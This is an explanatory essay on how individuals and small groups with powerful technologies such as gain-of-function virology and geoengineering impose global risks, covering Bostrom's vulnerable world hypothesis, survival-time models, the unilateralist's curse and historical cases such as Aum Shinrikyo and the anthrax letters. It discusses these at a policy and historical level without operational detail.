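# Worldwide harm from individuals and small groups with powerful technology, and the case for international enforcement

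## What does it mean for a small actor to impose costs on the whole world?

Some technologies let a single person, laboratory or small company harm, or risk harming, people in every country at once. The standard example comes from influenza research. In 2011 and 2012, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States altered H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects, so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters of the experiments expected them to improve disease surveillance and vaccine design. Opponents feared that the altered virus might escape by accident, or that somebody might use the results to start a pandemic deliberately. In either case, as Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) explain in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, the harm would fall on laboratory workers and on members of the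 public in any country, nearly all of whom had no say in whether the experiments went ahead. The laboratory, however, gains the publications and prestige that come with a striking result.

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that an action brings to people who had no part in the decision, and for which nobody compensates or charges them. Research often produces good externalities, as when a new vaccine helps people who didn't pay for its development. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a harmful example, an AI agent that orders supplies for a firm. Its orders affect the revenue of the firm's rivals and, where the goods matter for safety, the danger to workers, though neither group agreed to let the agent place them. The usual remedies for harmful externalities are liability, which makes the actor pay after the harm, and regulation, which limits the action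 beforehand.

In the H5N1 case, the research imposes a small risk of catastrophe on everyone, even though in most years no virus escapes and nobody outside the laboratory is harmed. This is a risk externality, and its size is the chance of the harm multiplied by its extent. The US government commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to estimate it. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this type starts a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent, and estimated that an escaped natural strain of influenza could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying the two low figures gives a rough average of 80 deaths a year, and the two high figures give 80,000.

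Other experts disagree far more widely than that. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) think that almost all research on dangerous pathogens can be done with negligible risk of global spread, except the creation of new pandemic strains. They estimated that this work has a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance per laboratory per year of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. *Gain-of-Function Research* recounts that Ron Fouchier, who led one of the H5N1 experiments, started from the same data, allowed for the special precautions in his own work, and arrived at one pandemic every 33 billion years. His estimate deserves little trust, because an analysis with so extreme a result is much more likely to contain a mistake than to be right. Bostrom describes such a mistake in *The Vulnerable World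 Hypothesis* (2019). American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

Economic theory predicts that people will take more risk than is good for society when they do not bear that risk themselves. Farquhar and colleagues describe a hidden subsidy in which the public in effect insures laboratories against the disasters they might cause, without charging a premium. Routine testing of laboratory workers, a cheap precaution, illustrates the problem. In *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 1,000 people, including 20 laboratory workers, in which one worker catches a virus resembling the original strain of SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, the infection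 grew into an outbreak of at least 50 cases in 42 per cent of runs. Testing the workers once a week cut that to 30 per cent on pessimistic assumptions and 20 per cent on optimistic ones. The model leaves out false positives, which makes the policy look somewhat better than it is. Still, high-containment laboratories do not routinely test their staff. The paper lists among the likely reasons the cost to the laboratory and risk assessments that focus more on danger to the workplace than on danger to society. A manager could reasonably decide against testing on these grounds, because the laboratory would pay for the tests while most of the benefit would go to people outside it.

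### Defection and global public goods

The absence of a pandemic is a global public good, meaning something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. An article in Angle Journal gives three reasons to expect that the world will provide too little of such goods. No organisation acts on behalf of everyone affected. A few firms or laboratories bear most of the cost of prevention and object loudly, while the benefit is spread over billions of people who hardly notice it. And many of the possible disasters have never happened, so money spent on preventing them looks like waste.

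People protect a public good by holding back from something, and defection is breaking a restraint that nearly everyone else keeps or would agree to. The definition includes restraints people would agree to because often no formal rule exists. For example, when 22 virologists announced plans to make another bird flu, H7N9, transmissible between mammals, there was no international regulation or guideline for deciding whether such work should go ahead (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014, *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*).

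How much damage a defector does depends on the problem. Angle Journal distinguishes a "commons" from a "wildfire". Climate change is a commons. If only New Zealand refused to cut its emissions, other countries would have to cut a little more, but the effort would survive. In a wildfire problem, one defector is enough to cause the harm, just as one dropped match can set a dry forest alight, so the only acceptable number of defectors is zero. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because everyone's protection depends on the least careful member. The article's main example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. An initial programme might cost a few billion dollars, which hundreds of individuals could afford, and its effects would reach the whole world almost at once.

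A small actor is an individual or a group far smaller than a state, such as a terrorist cell, a laboratory team, a start-up, or a billionaire with a climate project. "Small" refers to numbers and political weight, so a small actor can be rich or highly skilled. Comparing its actions to a dropped match that starts a wildfire can exaggerate the danger, because some feared harms never spread. Many people feared that publishing the H5N1 experiments would give terrorists a recipe, but later work showed that the changes were specific to the strain in that laboratory.

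### Four motives

Small actors defect for different reasons, and a remedy that works against one may do nothing against another.

Malice is the rarest cause of such harm. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result, and he thinks any large population contains a few of them. They might be motivated by ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks both would probably have used them. The threat of punishment does little to deter such people.

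Private gain is a much more common motive than malice. A researcher who wants a famous paper, or a company that wants to reach the market first, may accept a risk to everyone without wishing anyone harm, because they alone get the prestige or profit. Extortionists do harm deliberately, but for money, as when hackers have disabled the services of whole cities to collect a ransom.

Other people believe they are helping. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the government. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, held that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from scrutiny. Whether or not he was right, he did not need the agreement of anyone who thought he was wrong. When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the act will happen too often, a tendency that Bostrom and two co-authors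 named the unilateralist's curse. Similarly, the winning bidder at an auction has often overestimated the value of the lot. The person who most overestimates the benefits of a new technology, or most underestimates its dangers, is likely to use it first.

The last motive, carelessness, involves no intent to cause harm. In 2007 badly maintained drains at Pirbright, a British site for animal disease research, caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The government paid for the compulsory slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business and shoppers faced higher food prices. Farquhar and colleagues note that prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent. Human pathogens escape too. Cohen and colleagues count more than 50 documented accidental exposures to high-consequence pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and mention laboratory-linked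 outbreaks of SARS in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. Those events killed few people, but they show that a laboratory can release a dangerous virus by accident. By 2023, 51 laboratories of the highest biosafety level were in operation.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, extended the worry about small actors into a general claim about technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to careful policy.

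His main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stay silent without telling them why. If the US government had then closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly. Somebody would have published the answer out of vanity or in protest at the ban, and scientists abroad would have found it for themselves. Confiscating the ingredients would have meant confiscating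 glass, metal and batteries. Eventually hundreds of people, acting independently, would each have destroyed a city.

Physics does not work this way, so the story is not evidence that such a technology remains to be discovered. It does show how much the world's safety from private nuclear weapons has depended on the difficulty of producing fissile material, which has made these weapons comparatively easy to control through treaties and policing.

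The hypothesis itself has a conditional form. If technological development continues, then at some point humanity will attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely". The exception is a world that has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", his name for the present order of things. That condition has three features:

1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
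2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems or protects what countries share, least of all when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors, both people and states, pursue their own interest to a substantial degree, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

By devastation Bostrom means a disaster that kills 15 per cent or more of humanity, cuts world GDP by more than half for over ten years, or does harm on a similar scale. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and 15 per cent of today's population is more than a billion people. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and a disaster need not kill everyone to do that. The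 threshold is still very high. Gryphon's worst figure for an escaped influenza virus, 80 million deaths, is about 1 per cent of humanity, and only the very top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would pass the threshold. A small actor can therefore do enormous harm to the whole world without coming near devastation in Bostrom's sense, so the case for controlling small actors does not depend on his hypothesis.

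Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, typically states, are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
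- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets", after a hypothetical physics experiment that converts the Earth into exotic matter): a technology carries a hidden danger, and its users bring on the disaster by accident.

Type-1, the one that concerns small actors, covers technologies that make moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years under present conditions.

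However, Bostrom's typology fits some of the four motives better than others. Type-1 by definition concerns people who want destruction. A laboratory that takes risks with a virus for the sake of a publication looks more like Type-2a, which includes actors whose incentives lead them to impose risks on everyone else. But a laboratory is not a powerful actor in Bostrom's sense. An accident that surprises even careful scientists belongs under Type-0, but only if they would have gone ahead after taking everyone's interests into account. Most real cases of carelessness, such as neglected drains, do not meet that test.

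Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation is not necessarily doomed, because governments could in principle leave the default condition in time. He argues that general protection would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance than exist now, though he largely sets aside the drawbacks of both.

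### From relinquishment to regulation

The idea that an individual could have the destructive power of a state reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require scarce materials or the resources of a large government, and that their products might also copy themselves. He thought the only realistic answer was to stop developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

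The British astronomer Martin Rees warned in *Our Final Century* (2003) that terror or error could cause a catastrophe. The American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to very unlikely disasters in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004).

Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, agreed with Joy about the danger but rejected his remedy. He argued that governments had never managed to prohibit a whole technology that had valuable uses, and that the history of nuclear power suggested they never would. He added that a ban would stop research on the vaccines and detectors people need against anyone who ignores it, and would leave humanity more vulnerable to natural plagues and asteroids. He called instead for international agencies that could verify that states meet their obligations and sanction those that do not. His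 argument is strong against giving up entire fields, which is roughly what Joy had in mind, but weaker against giving up a particular line of work. Bostrom also regards a general halt to technology as hopeless, yet he thinks it sensible to discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for an easier route to nuclear weapons.

The United States has recently tried relinquishment on this narrower scale. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the White House science office approved a policy on 20 July 2026 that replaces the 2024 rules on dangerous pathogen research. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the policy bans federal support for "dangerous gain-of-function research", the category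 that the H5N1 experiments made notorious, and adds independent assessment of risky projects. Infectious disease and biosafety experts interviewed for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) object that the ban could leave the country less ready for the next outbreak, much as supporters of the H5N1 work argued in 2012. The ban works by withholding American federal money, so a laboratory abroad that takes none can continue the research.

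## How does the risk grow as more people gain a dangerous capability?

Suppose that N people could each carry out some catastrophic act, and that each of them has the same small probability, p, of doing it in any one year. The chance that a particular person refrains is 1 − p. If the N people decide independently of one another, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them acts is

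1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table works this out for a p of one in a million, which is an arbitrary value, and for half that value.

| People with the capability (N) | Average number of uses a year, p = 1 in a million | Chance of at least one use a year, p = 1 in a million | Chance of at least one use a year, p = 1 in 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
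| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

While N is small, the risk grows almost in proportion to it. Beyond a few million people, the annual chance is already close to certainty, so adding people mainly increases the number of disasters. The people in the last row are individually no more dangerous than those in the first. More time has the same effect as more people. If 100,000 people keep the capability for ten years, the chance of at least one use is 63 per cent, the same as for a million people over a single year.

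### A model of how long civilisation lasts

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used this arithmetic to estimate how long a civilisation survives once many of its members are able to end it. Sotos, a doctor with the California National Guard, was partly interested in astronomy, since short-lived civilisations would explain why nobody has detected any others. He writes E for the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and P for the yearly probability that any one of them triggers it, whether from hatred, folly or a badly designed safeguard. The chance that civilisation is still going after y years is

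C(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey).

The median survival time is the value of y at which C(y) equals one half, which for small P is about 0.7 / (E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilisation to have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, each leader could have at most a 0.035 per cent chance a year of ending it.

Sotos expects biotechnology to raise E greatly. In PubMed, an index of biomedical research, he found 1,555,661 different author names on papers about genetic techniques published between 2008 and 2015. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers. He acknowledges that far fewer people than this engineer organisms, and that some authors publish under more than one name. But he thinks a few innovations could quickly add 10,000 of these people to E. If P were then one in ten million, civilisation would have a 1 per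 cent chance of ending within about ten years and an even chance of ending within about 700.

In Sotos's most worrying scenario, hospitals might someday employ people who write genetic programs for individual patients and deliver them in replicating viruses. If the whole world had as many hospitals per head as the European Union, there would be 200,000 of them, with perhaps a million such staff. To keep the risk to 1 per cent over ten years, P would have to stay below one in a billion, which he suspects is impossible given human nature. If P were one in ten million, his formula gives a median survival time of seven years. If E also grows by 1 per cent a year, a median that would otherwise be 600 years shrinks to about 190.

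An earlier model by J. Cooper, which Sotos set out to generalise, gives a much longer span. Cooper imagined 10 billion people, each with a one in ten million chance a year of releasing an agent that kills about half of humanity, and found that extinction took 8,000 years on average. There would be about a thousand attacks in the first year, so civilisation would collapse almost at once. The span is presumably so long because each attack also kills potential attackers, and a small remnant with few of them can survive for a long time. Sotos's model, by contrast, ends at the first use and assumes that it always succeeds, so it leaves out the possibility that a failed or partial attack frightens governments into tightening their controls.

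### Weak points in the arithmetic

Sotos has a rough proxy for E but none for P. He assumes values for P such as one in ten million or one in a billion, and the choice between those two changes the median survival time a hundredfold. A few years without a disaster would not settle which value is right. If 100,000 people had a capability for ten years, that would be a million person-years. Even if each person had a three-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each year, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance that none occurred in that time.

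Sotos describes his survival times as the best case for any given average P, because he thinks any spread around the average can only shorten them. This is right if the spread comes from differences between people, since one person who acquires the skill in order to use it has a P of 1, however restrained everyone else is. But it is wrong if the spread represents uncertainty about a rate that everybody shares. Suppose p is equally likely to be zero or two in a million. The average is still one in a million, but with 10 million people the chance of a use within the year is about 50 per cent instead of 99.995 per cent, because if p is zero nobody would ever do it. So the near-certainty in the last row of the table depends on being sure that p is not far below one in a million.

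People's decisions are also not independent, which can raise or lower the risk. Bostrom expects that after one private nuclear attack the idea would be familiar everywhere, which would make imitators more likely. On the other hand, many projects need a team. If five strangers each have a one in a million chance of being willing, all five would almost never be willing, though five members of a cult might be because they follow the same leader.

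People with more skill may also be less willing to carry out an attack. It takes years to become a good virologist, and people who manage it tend to have careers, colleagues and other reasons not to want a catastrophe. If so, an estimate of the chance that a person will attack, based on the general population, is too high for today's experts. The risk would also rise faster than the number of capable people as the technology gets easier to use. Suppose that 100,000 specialists each have a one in 100 million chance a year of using a weapon, and that better tools then extend the capability to 10 million ordinary people with a chance of one in a million each. The number of capable people grows a hundredfold, but the expected number of attacks grows ten-thousandfold, from one in a thousand years to ten a year.

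Defences can lower the risk without changing anyone's motives. In Sotos's model, a reliable defence reduces E because people whose weapon no longer works are not counted. He doubts that E would stay at zero for long, because there may be very many possible attacks and each may need its own remedy. Somebody also has to detect the outbreak, then develop, test and manufacture a treatment, perhaps in billions of doses, and distribute it before the infection takes hold. Governments would have to decide to do all this in time. These are good reasons to doubt that any defence will be perfect, but an imperfect defence can still help. A vaccine that arrives late can still allow civilisation to survive a catastrophe, an outcome that Sotos's model leaves out.

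### How many attackers would it take?

Bostrom's account allows for attacks that civilisation survives. In his account, the less destructive a technology is, the easier it must be to use for it to threaten civilisation. A single successful group is enough if one release of its pathogen kills billions, as in Sotos's model, but bombs that each destroy one city must be easy enough for hundreds of people to use separately.

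Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and cannot be deterred. This is a share of the population, whereas p is a yearly probability. In a world of 8 billion people, it would mean more than 8,000 such people, but the risk depends on how many of them also have the capability. At a rate of one in a million, there would be only about a one in six chance that the 180,000 regular authors in Sotos's search included even one such person.

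Bostrom thinks that once a Type-1 vulnerability exists, halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly reduce the danger by 5 or 10 per cent than by half, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be. If an invention lets an average individual kill at least a million people, he considers it roughly equally likely that the number is one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed for devastation is then equally uncertain, and might be one, ten or a thousand.

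He does not give the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose the residual contains 8,000 people, all with access to the technology, and the number needed to destroy civilisation is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or in any further tenfold range. Civilisation is destroyed if the number needed is 8,000 or less. Cutting the residual to 4,000 prevents this only if the number needed is between 4,000 and 8,000. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 4,000 to 8,000 is about 8 per cent of the distance from 1 to 8,000, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent. Even a 90 per cent cut in the residual would reduce the risk by only about a quarter.

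Halving p reduces the risk much more when few people have the capability, which is why the risk almost halves in the table at the start of this section when N is 1,000 or 100,000. In a group that small, there is probably no willing attacker, and halving p nearly halves the chance that there is one. When millions have the capability, there are enough willing attackers that some would remain even if half were removed. Bostrom accepts this and recommends closer screening of laboratory staff in the first years after a dangerous discovery, while only specialists can use it. He thinks this would allow time for other measures but would not replace them.

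The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the residual or how they came to belong to it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that totalitarianism enlarges the residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysics graduate who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If Ćirković is right, policies against totalitarianism and programmes to deradicalise people would shrink the residual, while heavy surveillance might produce more of the people it is supposed to catch.

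A novel is weak evidence about how many people want to destroy the world, and even this one includes an American billionaire who comes to want this through radical environmentalism. On Bostrom's assumptions, shrinking the residual also does little good once a technology is widespread. Ćirković's argument matters more for the early stage, when one embittered specialist could decide the outcome, and as a warning about the side effects of preventive policing. He presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's.

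### The unilateralist's curse

The same formula applies to people who mean well, where p is the chance that someone mistakes a harmful act for a beneficial one. That chance can be far higher than one in a million. If it is 10 per cent, and anyone who makes the mistake goes ahead, the chance that at least one person acts is 41 per cent with five independent actors and 88 per cent with 20. Honest error can therefore be a serious risk when only a handful of laboratories or governments have a capability, while malice becomes one only when the capability is widespread or extremely destructive.

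Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, derive p, the chance that any one actor proceeds, from a simple model. An initiative has an unknown true value. Each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and the actor proceeds if the estimate is above zero. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high, so no individual is biased. If the true value is one standard deviation of the errors below zero, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of proceeding, and the chance that at least one of four actors proceeds is about a half. The average estimate becomes more accurate as the group grows, but the initiative goes ahead whenever the highest estimate is above zero, and the highest estimate tends to be more inflated in larger groups.

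The introduction of rabbits to Australia is an example. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did. He imported a dozen or two because he thought a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting, but rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The curse also works in reverse. When any one party can block an action, as with a veto in the United Nations Security Council or a treaty that every signatory must ratify, too little gets done.

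Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people who could act alone for the common good should lower their willingness to do so by enough to cancel the bias.

- **Talk first.** The actors can share their data and reasoning. This fails if they don't know who the others are, if they still disagree afterwards, or if the information is itself the danger.
- **Allow for the curse.** An actor can ask what the initiative is probably worth on the assumption that everyone else has looked at it and decided against. In one version of the model, a lone actor should proceed whenever the estimate is above zero, but one of two actors should require at least 0.54 and one of four should require 1. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision.
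- **Defer to the group.** An actor can keep a private opinion but follow a law, a custom or a majority vote, a policy they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Where no vote is possible, each actor can imagine one and follow the likely result.

Majority voting is very effective if the actors' errors are independent. With five actors who each have a 10 per cent chance of error, a majority wrongly approves the act less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when anyone can go ahead alone. If all five rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be wrong together. The unilateralist's curse is then weaker, because five actors are hardly more likely to make the mistake than one, but a vote also provides little protection against that mistake.

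Deferring to the group has worked before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. Deferring to national law is less reliable when the effects cross borders, because the country that thinks best of the initiative is the most likely to permit it, so the curse recurs among countries. It is also unclear who should vote. If three laboratories can do something that would affect millions of people, a vote among the three leaves out nearly everyone affected, as well as any scientists who never acquired the capability because they thought it a bad idea.

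Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissidents whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle, a point that the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up. But they reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset an excessive deference to authority. If scientists now win prizes for originality, that deference is weaker and the curse does more harm.

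This reply leaves open how much deference remains in any particular field. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that their principle would make matters worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. The case for the principle is stronger when the possible harm is vast and irreversible, because society can absorb many bad ideas for the sake of a few good ones only if it survives the bad ones.

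Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, makes a similar distinction. He accepts the theory but thinks that existing institutions already deal with most cases. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later tests exist to catch the dangers. Most new businesses are bad bets, yet society gains when people try them. International negotiations also make governments share information before anyone acts. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, so his reply largely supports the worry about small actors with new and dangerous tools. One of his examples is influenza research such as the H5N1 experiments, whose defenders relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Those procedures had developed to deal with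 ordinary research problems.

### Free drivers

Sharing information helps much less when people want different things than when they want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman studied a conflict between differing goals in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), which considers cooling the planet with reflective particles. Cutting emissions suffers from the free-rider problem, in which each country leaves the expensive work to others and too little gets done. Cooling by particles has the opposite problem, which Weitzman calls a "free-driver" externality. It might cost around $8 billion a year, so any determined country with a medium-sized economy could do it alone, and the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone. The result is too much cooling.

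His solution is a vote in which the required majority depends on how bad it is to cool the planet more than a country wants, compared with cooling it less. Let λ be the harm from too much cooling as a share of the two harms added together. If too much cooling is three times as bad as too little, λ is 0.75. If a fraction s of countries want the cooling, going ahead does harm in proportion to λ(1 − s), and holding back does harm in proportion to (1 − λ)s. Going ahead is better only when s is greater than λ, so in this example more than three-quarters of countries must be in favour.

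The rule also works when countries must choose an amount. For example, 100 countries might have preferred levels of cooling spread evenly between zero and one degree. With no rule, the country that wants the most cooling imposes one degree on the rest. A simple majority would settle on half a degree. With λ at 0.75, countries may increase the cooling only while more than three-quarters of them want more, so they stop at a quarter of a degree. If the cooling went above that, just over a quarter of the countries could bring it back down.

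In Weitzman's model this gives the best result for the world as a whole, and nobody has to pay anybody else. That is an advantage over agreements to cut emissions, which tend to fail because countries disagree about who should bear the cost. Weitzman calls the analysis exploratory and stresses that its assumptions are strong. In the examples above, every country suffers equally from a mistake of the same size, so a country that faces flooding gets no more weight than one that would be slightly inconvenienced. Countries must also agree on λ, and those that want cooling have a reason to argue for a low value. A country that loses the vote could still afford to go ahead.

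## How much harm can individuals and small groups do today?

No individual or small group has ever caused a civilisation-scale disaster. In the deadliest terrorist attack on record, on 11 September 2001, the attackers used hijacked airliners to kill almost 3,000 people. Private groups that used chemical or biological weapons have killed far fewer. Estimates of how dangerous small actors are now must therefore rely on failed attempts, small attacks, experiments that hurt nobody and, in the last few years, tests of what people can do with AI's help.

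### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and became an apocalyptic cult. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught first that his followers could avert the end of the world, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and offices in several other countries. According to *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, from ICT, an Israeli institute that studies terrorism, the cult's assets were worth between $300 million and $1 billion.

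In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a state. His account relies on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row, by a team under Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Aum spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. In 1990, after the cult lost badly in a parliamentary election, members brewed what they hoped was botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and the police noticed nothing. One member fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in a residential district. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's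 attack on the Tokyo subway two years later.

Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. He also thinks it would have failed even with one, because its members would have struggled to grow the bacteria, spread them effectively and avoid infecting themselves.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of three judges who seemed likely to rule against Aum in a property dispute. Seven people died. On 20 March 1995, with a police raid imminent, members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, gives a toll of 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Another count is 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured, nearly 1,000 of whom needed hospital care. The attack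 could have been worse. Aum had built a plant to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but had taken it out of service after an accident the previous summer.

Even so, sarin does not reproduce, so a much larger attack would still have harmed mainly the people near it. The biological agents that Aum seriously tried to make would also have harmed mainly people nearby, since neither botulism nor anthrax normally spreads from person to person. Aum wanted to end the world, but a successful attack with any of these weapons would have been a catastrophe for Tokyo rather than the whole world.

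### The anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 fell ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US Army medical researcher, had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died in an apparent suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*. The case therefore never went to court, and in 2011 a US National Academy of Sciences panel judged that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

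The response to the letters cost far more than the number of deaths would suggest. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) cites an estimate by researchers at Concordia University in Montreal that testing and cleaning buildings cost $320 million. Congress also gave the postal service more than $1 billion for its initial response. The investigation had 25 to 30 full-time staff, and investigators interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses on six continents.

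If the Justice Department is right, one man succeeded with anthrax where a cult with 10,000 members and a fortune had failed. But he had years of practice with anthrax at a government laboratory that studied it, so his case is a warning about insiders and only weak evidence of what a self-taught person could do.

### Horsepox

Highly skilled people can also cause alarm without meaning any harm. In January 2018 the virologist David Evans of the University of Alberta and two co-authors reported that they had made horsepox, a virus that virologists believe is extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox poses little danger to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories in the world officially keep the smallpox virus. The horsepox project cost about $100,000, according to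 press reports, and a World Health Organization advisory committee noted that it had not required exceptional knowledge, much money or much time.

Evans and the company that paid for the research hoped horsepox would make a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that a safer vaccine already existed and the paper would encourage anyone who wanted to bring smallpox back. The paper's defenders pointed out that other scientists had remade poliovirus in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, so no expert could have doubted that a poxvirus could be remade too.

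The defenders are probably right that specialists learned little about what was possible in principle. But a demonstration removes doubt about whether a project is worth attempting, and a small company could have afforded this one. The phrase "exceptional knowledge" could also mislead, because Evans had spent much of his career on poxviruses. The episode shows that a few experts with a good laboratory can do something that once seemed to need a national programme, and they did not need approval from any international body.

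### Private interventions in the climate

In July 2012 a company backed by the village of Old Massett, on the islands of Haida Gwaii in western Canada, dumped about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific. Iron feeds plankton, which feed fish and absorb carbon dioxide, and the company hoped to revive the local salmon fishery and sell carbon credits. The village contributed about 2.5 million Canadian dollars. Four years earlier, the parties to the main treaties on dumping at sea had agreed that nobody should fertilise the ocean except for legitimate research. Satellites recorded a large bloom of plankton, but scientists could not establish whether the salmon benefited or whether the iron did lasting damage.

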